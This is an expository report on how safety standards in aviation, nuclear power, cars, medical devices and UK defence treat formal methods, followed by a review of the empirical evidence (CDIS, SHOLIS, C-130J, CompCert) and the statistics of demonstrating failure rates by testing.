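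The task force writes "shall" where its members agree unanimously and "should" where most of them support a practice that some may not follow. The chapter on formal methods, revised for the 2026 edition, has seven "shall" clauses. None of them requires a developer to use a formal method. They apply to developers who have chosen one, and who must:

- base any credit they claim on the specific evidence the method produced and on what it contributes to the safety demonstration
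- identify whatever the formal specification cannot properly express, such as timing or the use of resources, and specify it by other means
- document any other limitations of the methods and tools
- justify their choice of methods and tools for the intended use
- provide objective evidence that somebody has used the method successfully on a comparable application
- document the procedures and constraints for using the methods and tools
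- specify the system requirements in a notation that is unambiguous and that all the technical staff involved can understand.

The demand for an earlier success makes it hard to use a new method for the first time, though success on a comparable system in another industry could presumably count. The last condition could rule out a notation that only proof specialists can read.

The chapter puts proof under "should", so a developer could write a formal specification and comply with every "shall" without proving anything. One clause recommends logical reasoning to show that the formal descriptions are correct, consistent and complete, with mathematical analysis of inputs, outputs and dynamic behaviour "where appropriate". Others recommend training, documentation in ordinary language, and tools that check a specification for consistency and animate it so engineers can see how the system would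 behave. For some graphical design methods that generate code automatically, the task force still recommends testing, inspections or static analysis, because the built-in checks can miss errors of meaning.

The separate chapter on programmable logic chips is just as flexible. The verification techniques for a chip "shall be adequate to demonstrate safety". Formal verification is the first of eight examples, and the others include several kinds of simulation and black-box testing.

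The regulators give three reasons for their caution. No existing theory covers all the features of a real system, so each analysis deals with only some of them. A proof checks the system against a specification, which may not describe what nuclear safety requires. Few people have the necessary skills, and acquiring them takes a large initial investment. These difficulties are real, but the first also applies to testing, since no test campaign covers every feature of a system.

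At the start of a nuclear project, the operator and the regulator agree on what evidence the operator will provide and how it will support the case for safety. The value of a proof depends on that agreement, and offering one does not automatically exempt the developer from any particular test. A proof may also create more work for the independent assessor, who has to use different tools from the developer's where practicable. National regulators can ask for more than the common position does, as they did for the Darlington and Sizewell B reactors.

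The common position complements IEC 60880, the IEC's standard for software in the most critical nuclear systems. For safety systems, the common position's example of graded requirements lists the principles of the standard's 1986 edition. An operator may relax IEC 60880's requirements for less critical systems but has to justify doing so, for instance by citing a standard written for those systems.

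### Cars and medical devices

ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Its software part rates techniques in tables, much as IEC 61508 does. In the 2018 edition, formal verification of software units has no recommendation at ASIL A and B and is only "recommended" at C and D. Semi-formal verification is "highly recommended" at C and D, and ordinary static analysis is "highly recommended" at every level. Static analysis based on abstract interpretation is listed separately and is "recommended" at every level.

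The developer chooses a combination of techniques from the table and explains why it is adequate. The standard prefers techniques with higher ratings, so a carmaker needs no special justification for skipping formal verification, even for brakes or steering. A carmaker that formally verifies its code can include the proof in its combination, but the standard does not list any tests it may then omit. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods more strongly, rating them "highly recommended" at its top level.

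IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has three classes, the highest of which, class C, is for software whose failure could lead to death or serious injury. The standard specifies processes and tasks, and the manufacturer decides how to carry them out. The manufacturer must establish its own strategies, methods and procedures for verifying software units. It could choose proof for this step, but it would still have to test the complete software system. The standard does not rate formal methods or any other technique. An annex suggests IEC 61508 as a source of good methods, and that standard recommends formal methods but does not require them.

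| Sector | Top level | Status of formal methods | Permitted substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (DO-178C and DO-333) | Level A | Optional, and can replace some tests | Reviews, analyses and tests |
| Nuclear power (regulators' common position) | Safety systems | Optional, with conditions on their use | Other evidence agreed with the regulator |
| Cars (ISO 26262-6) | ASIL D | Recommended | Semi-formal verification, static analysis and tests |
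| Medical devices (IEC 62304) | Class C | Not rated | Methods chosen by the manufacturer |

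## What happened when the British defence ministry required formal methods?

In April 1991 the British Ministry of Defence issued Defence Standard 00-55, which required suppliers to specify safety-critical software formally and to verify it by proof or rigorous argument. Much of the defence industry objected, but the ministry kept the requirement until 2005, when it dropped the standard and let suppliers choose how to show that their systems were safe. It later brought 00-55 back in a different form, recommending civil standards that do not require proof.

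The ministry had more power over suppliers than the committees behind IEC 61508 or EN 50716, because it both wrote the standard and bought the equipment. It could put 00-55 into a contract, and a supplier who wanted the work had to accept it.

### From the 1980s to the interim standard

The idea took shape inside the ministry in the early 1980s, according to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991). In 1986 ACARD, a government advisory council, published a report raising concerns about software in safety-critical applications. The ministry then began working to reduce the risk from software flaws in defence equipment, according to *Safety Management* (Geary, 1991), which was written from inside the ministry's naval procurement branch.

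British government researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern already had experience with the techniques and had developed tools for analysing programs. Two commercial products, MALPAS and SPADE, grew out of that work. SPADE later became SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada with tools for proving properties of the code.

In April 1989 a member of parliament asked whether the new standard would make formal methods mandatory. The minister replied that the consultation would settle how far the standard would require them (Hansard (1989)). The draft appeared the following month and required both formal specification and formal verification. Several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw the draft, according to *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, by Cliff Jones and Martyn Thomas. The ministry still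 issued it as an interim standard.

The ministry did make one useful change between the 1989 draft and the 1991 text by removing the list of eight approved methods, which included Z, VDM and temporal logic. Suppliers had to use a formal method but could choose which one.

A companion standard, 00-56, covered hazard analysis, and suppliers used it to decide which software was critical enough for 00-55 to apply. The two standards changed several times over the next two decades.

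| Date | 00-55 (software) | 00-56 (hazards and safety management) |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Draft for comment | Draft for comment |
| April 1991 | Interim standard | Interim standard |
| December 1996 | | Issue 2 |
| August 1997 | Issue 2 | |
| December 2004 | | Interim Issue 3, the first goal-based version |
| April 2005 | Obsolete | |
| June 2007 | | Issue 4 |
| 2014 | Ministry has decided to reissue it | |

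### What suppliers had to do

The 1991 standard applied to all software in defence equipment that the ministry classed as safety critical. Williams (1992), in *Formal Methods in the Development of Safety Critical Software Systems*, a report for an American nuclear weapons laboratory, summarises the main steps:

1. Write the specification twice, in English and in a formal notation.
2. Check the formal version against the English one, for instance by building a prototype or animating the specification.
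3. Write the design in a formal notation too, and show by formal proof or rigorous argument that it meets the specification.
4. Verify the code against the design.
5. Translate the code with an approved and validated compiler.

The words "or rigorous argument" gave suppliers considerable freedom. Barroca and McDermid explain in *Formal Methods* that a rigorous argument is much less detailed than a formal proof and leaves out obvious steps, like the three-step argument about the level-crossing counter. They thought rigorous arguments gave much of the benefit at a much lower cost, and expected large projects to use them.

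The ministry also required independent verification and validation, and an independent safety assessment, so that people other than the designers would check the work. The guidance volume, the Ministry of Defence's *The Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991), has separate clauses for the design team, the verification team and the safety auditor. The ministry required static analysis too, covering how information flows through the program and how much time and memory the program uses. Under EN 50716, by contrast, a supplier can use static analysis in place of a proof.

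The main limit on the requirement was that the 1991 standard covered only safety-critical software, so a supplier could save a lot of work by confining the dangerous functions to a small part of the program. Under 00-56, the hazard analysis started with the whole system and went into detail only for the most critical parts. In fields with a mature safety culture, suppliers could apply established design rules instead of a deep analysis. The guidance to 00-55 also had a clause on existing software, a difficult case because its developers may never have written a formal specification.

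After eight years of complaints from suppliers, the ministry extended the standard to more software. The second issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), covered all safety-related software, a broader class than safety-critical software. Jones and Thomas report that it kept the requirement for formal methods.

### The objections

Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, recalls the launch of the interim standard at Malvern. One company speaker after another insisted that the standard "couldn't be made to work", and none proposed another way to improve software. Amey was not a neutral witness, because he worked for Praxis, the company that sold SPARK. But Jones and Thomas also describe strong opposition, and the objections had some merit.

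Cost was the most serious problem. According to Williams, studies funded by the ministry itself had found that proofs of correctness were expensive and that the techniques might not be mature enough for large systems. A supplier could prove small programs or parts of a system correct, but it was risky to infer from those proofs that the whole system was correct. Barroca and McDermid agreed that full formal verification was very expensive at the time. They thought the expense was justified only where failure would have very serious consequences, as it would in safety-critical systems.

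Engineers at Rolls-Royce and Associates, however, reported no increase in cost or development time when they used a formal specification and proofs, along with more conventional methods, to develop protection software for a nuclear reactor. They spent more effort on the specification than they had on earlier projects, but less on rework. This was one company's account of one project, and a supplier with no experience of formal methods had little reason to expect the same result.

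Few engineers had the skills to use formal methods. Williams notes that undergraduate computer science courses did not usually cover them. He thought most practising engineers could learn to read and write formal specifications, but that proofs required more advanced training. Praxis found that a day of discrete mathematics and a four-day course were enough for computer science graduates to start reading a specification. Learning to write a good one took longer and required help from experienced colleagues.

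Tools were a related problem. Barroca and McDermid warned that formal verification depended on proper tools, which were complex and needed checking themselves.

The requirement was also poorly suited to equipment bought abroad. A foreign manufacturer works to its own country's standards and has little reason to redesign its development process for one customer. A buyer could instead ask for extra analysis of the software, as happened with the American C-130J transport aircraft. Lockheed developed the aircraft's mission computer to meet the civil aviation standard DO-178B, among others. Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* reports that the Royal Air Force, the lead military customer, asked for additional static analysis, and that engineers in Britain later carried out proofs on the code. This worked partly because Lockheed had already written most of the software in SPARK, which made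 the engineers' job much easier than it would have been with an ordinary program.

Amey suggests that some of the hostility came from self-interest. He says companies often depended on a few exceptional programmers to make imperfect methods work, and managers asked these programmers whether to adopt new ones. They were unlikely to recommend a technique that would make them less important. This may explain some of the resistance, but Amey offers no evidence beyond his own experience, and the programmers could have been protecting their status and still have been right about the cost.

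### The ministry's reasons

Geary's article, which is mainly about 00-56, explains why the ministry wanted to act before a serious accident forced it to. Engineers had traditionally written safety rules after things went wrong, which worked for simple machinery whose design changed slowly. But software-based systems were changing so quickly that engineers were already building the next generation by the time they had learned from the last.

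Weapons also lack some of the protections of civil systems, which can often shut down or hand control to a person when something goes wrong. Many defence systems work too fast for a person to take over, and shutting down may be more dangerous than continuing. Geary gives the example of a close-in weapon system, the gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles, where the crew may die if it stops working during an attack.

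Geary also argued that early analysis would save money, because fixing a design flaw after production typically cost 100 times as much as fixing it during specification and design. The hazard analysis in 00-56 would keep costs down by directing the most expensive methods to the most critical components.

These are good reasons to take great care with software early, but a supplier could have accepted all of them and still preferred thorough reviews and testing to proof. The case for formal methods in particular had to rest on results, and in 1991 there were few. Barroca and McDermid, who favoured formal methods in principle, thought them "both over-sold and under-used".

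### One project that followed the whole standard

The interim standard had existed for about five years before anyone tried to follow all of it. Chapman describes SHOLIS, a shipboard system that advises the crew on whether a helicopter can operate safely, as the first system whose developers tried to meet every requirement. The ministry had made the standard mandatory for the project, and Praxis developed the software in 1996 and 1997.

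Praxis wrote the specification in Z and the code in SPARK. Its engineers proved that none of the software could raise certain run-time errors, but they proved only the safety-critical code against the specification. They reported that proof was more cost-effective than testing at finding faults. Chapman, who worked for Praxis, says the available tools were good enough and the team needed only the qualifications and experience expected of engineers on any safety-critical project.

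SHOLIS disproved the claim that nobody could make the standard work, but it didn't show that a typical defence supplier could, because Praxis owned the tools and had used formal methods for years. The formal specification also left out some requirements. For example, the engineers could not express in Z that the system had to keep running while somebody replaced circuit boards, and some late problems involved requirements of this kind.

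Few other standards went as far. In May 1993 a researcher asked on a mailing list whether anyone knew of similar standards that required formal methods. Carreno (1993), replying from NASA in *UK interim defence procurement standard 00-55*, cited DO-178B, which permitted formal methods but did not require them. British suppliers could therefore fairly say the ministry required work their civil customers did not.

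### Safety cases instead of prescribed methods

By the early 2000s the ministry was reviewing its safety standards as a group. McDermid's *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards* traces the proposals for change to industry's experience of using the standards and to a ministry programme called Standards Breakthrough. The review led to a new version of 00-56, dated 17 December 2004.

The new 00-56 was a goal-based standard, which stated what the supplier had to show and left the method open. Hamilton (2005) explains in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* that the supplier had to justify the system with a safety case, an explicit argument supported by compelling evidence. The supplier could still offer a formal proof as evidence, but could also rely on test results, operating records or anything else that supported the argument.

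Hamilton says this gave suppliers more flexibility, especially when they used commercial off-the-shelf components. A supplier who cannot prove a commercial operating system correct may still be able to show that it has worked well elsewhere or that the rest of the system would limit the effects of its failure.

According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014), the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005. One catalogue of standards lists 00-55 as superseded on 17 December 2004, the date of the new 00-56, so the ministry had probably decided to replace 00-55 by then and completed the formalities in April.

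### Why did the ministry drop the requirement?

The documents show the order of events and the general aims of the reform, but not how much each possible reason mattered.

The ministry stopped prescribing development processes in general, including many that had nothing to do with proof. This is evidence against the explanation that formal methods had failed. If the ministry had lost confidence only in formal methods, it could have deleted the clauses requiring them and kept the rest of 00-55. Amey says many people in industry believed that formal methods had failed, but he disputes this, pointing to SHOLIS and other successful projects.

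Suppliers' opposition alone does not explain why the ministry changed course in 2004. They had opposed the requirement from the start, and the ministry had resisted them in 1991 and again in 1997. Their experience was, however, one of the reasons for the review.

The growing use of commercial components seems a better explanation for the timing. It fits the reason Hamilton gives for the new approach, and it made a general requirement for proof harder to apply as suppliers bought more of their software instead of writing it. The ministry may also have wanted to make suppliers responsible for their own arguments, though this is speculation. A company that has followed every prescribed step can blame the standard when something goes wrong.

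All these reasons could have played a part. The ministry did not have a record of many projects that had followed 00-55 in full to compare with projects that had not. Its decision is therefore weak evidence about whether the requirement made defence software safer.

### Why the ministry needed software requirements again

The ministry expected the new 00-56 to provide guidance on developing and buying safety-related software. Jolliffe says this guidance "proved elusive" despite several attempts. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, describes one attempt, a standard of best practice that a ministry-backed research initiative produced for the 2007 edition of 00-56. Meanwhile people kept downloading 00-55, which remained one of the most popular defence standards years after the ministry had declared it obsolete.

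The difficulty was deciding how much evidence was enough. *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a conference paper on the 2007 edition, calls this one of the most subtle questions in building a safety argument. Suppose one supplier offers a proof that a missile cannot launch without two separate commands, and another offers 5,000 successful tests. The ministry could have rejected the second bid under the old 00-55 for not using formal methods, but under the new 00-56 it had to judge whether the tests were compelling. Its staff needed the expertise to defend that judgement.

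Fixed-price contracts made this worse. Under a goal-based standard, a buyer who has signed the contract has trouble arguing that the supplier's safety programme is inadequate, according to *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013), a set of notes compiled from other people's work. The supplier has priced the work it planned and can ask for more money for anything else. Under a prescriptive standard, every bidder has to include the same work in its price.

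Australia's defence standard Def(Aust) 5679 kept closer to the original British approach. According to Loebl's notes, it was prescriptive and emphasised formal methods for achieving the highest integrity levels. It assigned those levels using a scheme based on "levels of trust", which was more complex than the British one. Australia's defence authorities therefore also thought the most critical software called for formal methods, though emphasising them is weaker than requiring them for all safety-critical software.

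By 2014 the Ministry of Defence had decided to reissue 00-55, mainly because it needed clarity and consistency when buying safety-related software. It titled the new version *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements in Defence Systems* and kept the goal-based approach in the edition of 00-56 that it published alongside. Jones and Thomas say the reissued 00-55 recommends civil standards such as DO-178 and IEC 61508. Neither of those two requires a proof, so a supplier has to produce one only if the ministry asks for it in the contract.

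## How strong is the evidence that formal methods prevent dangerous failures?

There is good evidence that engineers using formal methods find faults that reviews and tests miss, and that formally verified code contains very few faults of the kind the proof rules out. It is harder to establish whether this prevents accidents, because software rarely causes them and nobody builds the same system many times with and without proofs. The main studies therefore count faults, and most of those faults could never hurt anyone.

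Many of the figures also come from companies with an interest in favourable results, above all Praxis, which sold SPARK. Chapman, of Praxis, describes three successful projects and one less successful one, but companies have little reason to publicise their failures.

### An air traffic system with two kinds of code

In 1992 Praxis delivered CDIS, a system of nearly 200,000 lines of code that shows air traffic controllers in London arriving and departing flights, the weather and the state of airport equipment. Praxis wanted to know whether formal methods had improved the code, so it opened its records to outside researchers. Pfleeger and Hatton published the analysis in *Investigating the influence of formal methods* (1997), and Finney (1998) reproduces many of the figures in a thesis.

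Praxis had designed somewhat more than half the code in formal notations and the rest informally. The researchers compared the two groups of code using about 3,000 fault reports from before delivery.

| | Formal design | Informal design |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of delivered code | 102,326 | 78,278 |
| Changes after fault reports, per thousand lines | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Modules changed | 78% | 71% |
| Faults found in unit testing, per module | 0.46 | 0.70 |

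The first comparison shows little difference. Formal design looks better in unit testing, and the gap widens when faults are counted per thousand delivered lines instead of per module, to about 2.3 for the formally designed code and 6.2 for the other code. The formally designed code also had fewer faults after delivery, according to lecture notes by Tian (2014), in *Empirical Software Engineering*. Amey reports about 0.75 faults per thousand lines in service for the whole system, nearly ten times better than comparable air traffic systems.

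These differences may have other causes. Praxis designed the user interface informally, and interface code probably has different kinds of faults from the code behind it. Testing methods also differed between groups. The network software had only 0.13 faults per module, but the testers ran it end to end instead of module by module, so they could have missed some. Praxis had also specified much of the system formally, which may have improved even the informally designed code. The researchers found all the code unusually simple, however Praxis had designed it, and thought the formal specification was the likely reason.

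CDIS provides little evidence about the value of proof, because its developers attempted few proofs and never formally connected the specification to the design. But one attempt, on the network software, exposed a concurrency fault that Finney says testing would not have shown.

Finney criticizes a better-known result much more strongly. IBM had specified part of CICS, its transaction-processing system, in Z, and reported that customers found 2.5 times fewer problems in that part. This may be true, but nobody outside IBM could check it. The Z part had only 37,000 lines, which IBM had not chosen at random. Finney thinks IBM probably compared them with 768,000 other lines, most of them old code already in heavy use. The figures covered only the first eight months after release, and the published graph has no scale on its vertical axis.

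### Proof and testing on the same project

SHOLIS, the helicopter advice system that Praxis built under Defence Standard 00-55, allows a more direct comparison because the same team used both proof and testing and logged what each found. In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, King, Hammond and colleagues report 330 faults over 19 person-years of work. Three of the four authors worked for Praxis.

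A 1999 version of the paper, by King and others, gives the breakdown by phase, using a slightly wider definition of a fault. These are the phases whose main purpose was to find faults:

| Phase | Share of all faults found | Share of total effort | First share divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Unit test | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Integration test | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
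| Proofs about the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Acceptance test | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

For the same effort, the engineers proving properties of the specification found ten times as many faults as the unit testers. Those proving the code found about twice as many, although much of the unit testing was already complete.

These figures depend partly on order, because whoever looks first finds the easy faults. The specification proofs came before any other verification phase in the table, although two teams had already formally reviewed the specification. King and colleagues also give a stronger comparison. While the proofs were under way, an independent team analysed the same specification to write about 300 pages of system tests. With similar effort, the proof engineers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. Finding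 faults was not the test writers' main job, but they did have to read the specification closely.

Most of the faults the code proofs revealed were run-time errors, such as overflows, that could happen only in very unlikely circumstances. An engineer found a more serious fault while trying to prove that a safety rule always held: a path through the program that broke the rule. A developer then put the system into a plainly invalid state by pressing a few buttons at the test installation.

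Unit testing found errors in the fixed-point arithmetic of two small but critical calculations. The code proofs could not have exposed these errors because SPARK's proof tools could not reason precisely about rounding. King and colleagues sampled a few of the other faults that unit testing found and confirmed that a proof would have exposed them.

King and colleagues did not analyse how severe the faults were, so a trivial slip and a lethal error may count equally in the table. They also say that 330 faults are "certainly not large enough to be conclusive". SHOLIS was a single program on a single processor, and they say they could not have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system. Ladkin (2016) points out in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects* that formal techniques have improved since then, so the result may understate how effective they are now.

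As of 2004, Amey knew of no errors reported in SHOLIS during sea trials and early use. That is encouraging, but a rare fault could easily go unnoticed in a few years of use on a few ships.

Amey also describes a hardware case in which Bell Labs engineers in Spain had simulated a communications controller extensively and were confident that it was correct. Colleagues offered to run a model checker on the nearly finished design and very quickly found an error that would at least have slowed the device and more probably caused it to lose transmissions. The model checker also helped them propose and check a correction.

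### The C-130J analysis

Supporters of formal methods have also relied on the British analysis of software for the C-130J transport aircraft. According to Granville and Harrison (1998), the Ministry of Defence commissioned it because the aircraft had many safety-critical software systems. Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK*, a promotional paper, reports that analysts found safety-critical errors in code already certified to DO-178B Level A. It also reports that the SPARK code had one tenth the error rate of ordinary Ada, which in turn had one tenth the error rate of C. Amey (2004) gave a similar summary in an online forum, citing an article by Andy German of the defence company QinetiQ.

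Daniels (2019), one of the analysts, disputes an important part of this account in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a mailing-list discussion. Daniels says that most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification when the analysts, who were working in parallel with the developers, examined it. They recorded seven categories of anomaly, ranging from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents. Daniels analysed the worst program, which was written in C and had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its supplier had never written safety-critical software. The certification representative rejected the program, and another vendor supplied a replacement.

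The analysis therefore cannot show how many faults survive normal certification. Daniels does accept the ranking of the languages and recalls that SPARK had the lowest rate, at four anomalies per thousand lines, but the analysis included only one SPARK program. In the same discussion, Mike Ellims asked whether the better result came from the language or the programmers. Hills (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, added that universities teach Ada as part of engineering reliable systems and C simply as programming. Suppliers also varied widely. The best C program had a lower defect rate than the average Ada program, according to a message in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, a later thread on that list.

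If the SPARK program's low rate was due to SPARK, it is evidence for using a precisely defined language with automatic checks, not for proof. Lockheed had run only the simplest form of static analysis on the code, and others carried out the proofs afterwards. Using such a language and its checks costs a developer much less than proving that a program meets its specification.

### Looking for faults in proved software

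Researchers can also take software that someone has already proved correct and try to break it.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers by generating random C programs, compiling each one with several compilers and comparing the results. If two compiled versions of a valid program behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, many of them in GCC and LLVM, which much of the software industry relies on.

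The researchers also tested CompCert, a compiler that Airbus uses so that what it proves about its source code also holds for the executable code. They found faults in CompCert too, but only in parts that its proof did not cover, such as the unproved first stage of translation. After its developers fixed these, about six processor-years of further testing found no case of CompCert generating wrong code. At the time, it was the only compiler they had tested for which they could report this result. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC, which leaves fewer opportunities for error. Still, this is some of the best evidence available, because the researchers had not built CompCert themselves and they used the same kind of test on every compiler.

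In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, that keep data consistent across several computers. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were where proved code met unproved code, for instance where the program read from a network or a disk and the operation did not behave as the proof assumed. The others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

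In both studies the proofs held, and the remaining faults were in what the proofs left out or assumed. An assessor could use this result to decide where to concentrate the testing of a proved system. It also means that a buyer learns very little from the label "formally verified" unless the developer says which parts the proof covers.

### The requirements objection

When engineers prove code correct, they prove that it meets its requirements. If those requirements are wrong, the program will do the wrong thing despite the proof, and many of the most serious failures seem to begin with wrong requirements.

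The usual evidence comes from *Out of Control*, a report by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The regulator examined 34 incidents involving control systems and classified each by the phase of the system's life in which its primary cause arose.

| Phase | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
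| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

A proof that the code met its specification could have helped with at most the five design and implementation incidents, and perhaps with some of the seven changes. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and not random, and some of the faults had nothing to do with software. Even so, the gap between 15 and five is wide enough to take seriously.

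By contrast, most ordinary software defects appear to originate in design and coding. *Introduction and Overview*, a book chapter from Cambridge University Press, gives three estimates, in which design and coding account for 89%, 58% and 60% of defects, and requirements and specification account for 9%, 30% and 20%.

The two sets of figures are compatible. Developers remove most coding errors before delivery because testing the program against its specification exposes them. A wrong requirement can survive testing because the tester works from the same wrong document, so the program passes. Requirements faults could therefore be a minority of all defects and still cause a large share of the accidents.

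Later changes to the software are a separate difficulty. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) reports that the Food and Drug Administration attributed 242 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to faulty software, and that developers had introduced the defect during maintenance in 192 of them. A proof applies only to the version it was written for, so developers have to repeat or repair it after every change. King and colleagues thought it too early to say what this would cost on SHOLIS.

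### Does formal specification expose bad requirements?

Supporters reply that formal methods can start with the requirements. Engineers who write requirements in a formal notation can check them for contradictions and gaps before anyone writes code. Sieker (2015), in *Proposal for Improving the Applicability of Formal Methods*, accepts that most errors in critical systems arise in the requirements and sees this as a reason to use formal methods there. Sieker points out that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not require anyone to check that the requirements are consistent or complete.

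No list of requirements can cover everything, so in *The Use of Formal Methods*, Ladkin asks only for relative completeness, meaning that the requirements rule out every danger that their own language can describe. In Ladkin's example of a stable door, if the language includes a door and a horse, the engineers must decide whether to shut the door before the horse bolts or leave it open so the horse does not charge into it. They cannot be expected to mention poisonous fumes from the oil on the hinges, because nothing in the language refers to oil. At the level crossing, engineers would have to say what happens to a car between the barriers if their language included cars. If it included only trains and barriers, no check would reveal the omission.

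SHOLIS allows a test of the reply. For each operation in the specification, such as selecting a set of operating limits, the engineers had to prove that it could produce a valid result whenever somebody might use it. King and colleagues sorted 32 of the faults that emerged:

- In 11, an operation contradicted itself or a rule that was always supposed to hold.
- In seven, the specification left out a case, such as raising a value that was already at its upper limit.
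- In six, the specification was logically sound but described the wrong behaviour.
- In four, it ignored the order of events, for instance by not recording that an operator had to make a selection before using a certain page.
- In four, it did not say what happened to part of the system's state.

Most of these are the inconsistencies and omissions that supporters say formal specification will expose, and two formal reviews had missed them. The six cases of wrong behaviour, however, broke no rule of logic. The engineers noticed them because constructing a proof forced them to work out exactly what the specification meant, which differed from what they understood the system should do. This benefit may shrink as tools do more of the proving. At least one SHOLIS developer said that the team learned most from the proof steps the tool could not complete automatically.

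SHOLIS also shows the limits of this reply. After about 150 proofs at the specification level, the system validation testers still found more than a fifth of all the faults. Many of these came from the original requirements or from mistakes in translating them into Z. Checking a specification on its own can reveal contradictions, but not whether it describes the right system. The formal model also left out some requirements, such as the one about replacing circuit boards while the system was running.

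Barroca and McDermid explain that better tools cannot remove this limit because engineers cannot know that they have identified every threat to a system, and so can never be sure that a specification is complete.

Other projects support the reply, though with less detail. An industry group tried to specify TCAS, the collision avoidance system on large airliners, in English but gave up because the logic was too complex. University researchers wrote a formal specification instead, and Amey reports that people with no expertise in the notation could review it and build from it. Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues, in *Experiences Using Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling*, describe three spacecraft projects in which engineers modelled fault protection requirements that were still changing and fed the results back to the developers. Easterbrook and Callahan (1997), in *Formal Methods for V&V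 of partial specifications*, found lightweight methods promising even for outside reviewers who had to work quickly from incomplete documents. The faulty heading-switch requirement at Rockwell Collins is another example.

So the objection holds against a developer who proves the code but leaves the requirements in ordinary prose. It is much weaker against one who formalises and analyses the requirements first, although that developer still has to ask pilots, drivers and operators whether the specification describes what they need.

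### The evidence for techniques that standards already require

EN 50716 makes unit testing, coding standards and traceability mandatory at SIL 4, although the evidence that they work is no better than the evidence for formal methods, and in some cases is worse. Critics often ask for proof that formal methods work, and it is fair to ask the same about these mandatory practices.

Ladkin says there is "no reliably-demonstrated causal connection" between the methods developers follow and the quality of what they produce. The National Research Council found that certification schemes for dependable software had a mixed record, and that some were largely ineffective or even counterproductive. It also complained that there was no coherent source of information about software failures, and without one nobody can work out which techniques prevent them.

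Aviation has the strongest record. According to the council's report, software had contributed to several accidents and near misses by 2007 but had not generally been the direct cause of a disaster.

Even so, that record reflects the whole system of certification, training and backup equipment, so it does not show how much any one technique contributed. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) considers the evidence that DO-178B works and discusses several possible explanations. Certified software also fails. In 2005, the instruments on a Boeing 777 flying from Perth indicated that it was both going too fast and about to stall. An accelerometer had failed, and because of a flaw, the software did not check it again after a restart.

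Some evidence supports disciplined processes in general. Hall's *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* reproduces industry averages for firms graded by the maturity of their development process, which fall from 7.5 defects per thousand lines at the lowest grade to 1.05 at the highest. Hall compares these with 0.04 for a security system that Praxis built with formal methods. Firms with mature processes, like firms that use formal methods, probably also hire better engineers and take on different work, which weakens both comparisons.

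DO-178B requires a stricter measure of test coverage at Level A than at Level B, but Praxis Critical Systems reports no significant difference in error rates between the two levels in the C-130J software. This seems to be evidence against the stricter requirement, which is expensive to meet. But if, as Daniels says, most of the code had not been through verification, we can't use the comparison to judge the value of the tests.

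SHOLIS remains the most useful comparison. Unit testing found no more faults than the optional proofs of the specification and took ten times as much effort. System validation testing did much better than unit testing, and King and colleagues still expected to need tests for compilers, hardware and timing. One project is not conclusive, but its results support requiring tests of the whole system more than they support requiring unit tests while leaving proof optional.

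## Can a proof be turned into a failure rate?

There is no accepted rule for converting a proof into a failure rate. SIL 4 requires a continuously running function to have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The proof for the level-crossing controller showed that the barrier is down whenever a train is in the section, provided the sensors and hardware behave as assumed. That statement is either true or false, so it gives no basis for calculating failures per hour.

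Some engineers doubt that software has a failure rate, because the same input in the same state always gives the same result. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that a program either meets its specification or does not. But they point out that its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures do too. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its surroundings. For example, the original crossing controller fails when a second train enters before the first has left, which might happen every day on a busy line and never on a quiet branch line.

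### How long would a test have to run?

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). A tester who has seen no failures can rule out a rate of *r* or worse with 99% confidence once a program that bad would have had only a 1% chance of getting through. For a confidence of 1 − *α*, that means e^(−*rt*) = *α*, which gives:

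*t* = −ln(*α*) / *r*

At 99% confidence, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, so the test for a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour takes about 4.6 × 10⁸ hours, or some 52,500 years. For a function that acts only on demand, the same reasoning gives the number of failure-free demands needed. The table shows the minimum testing that would support each level.

| SIL | Failure-free running | Failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|
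| 4 | 52,500 years | 46,000 |
| 3 | 5,250 years | 4,600 |
| 2 | 525 years | 460 |
| 1 | 53 years | 44 |

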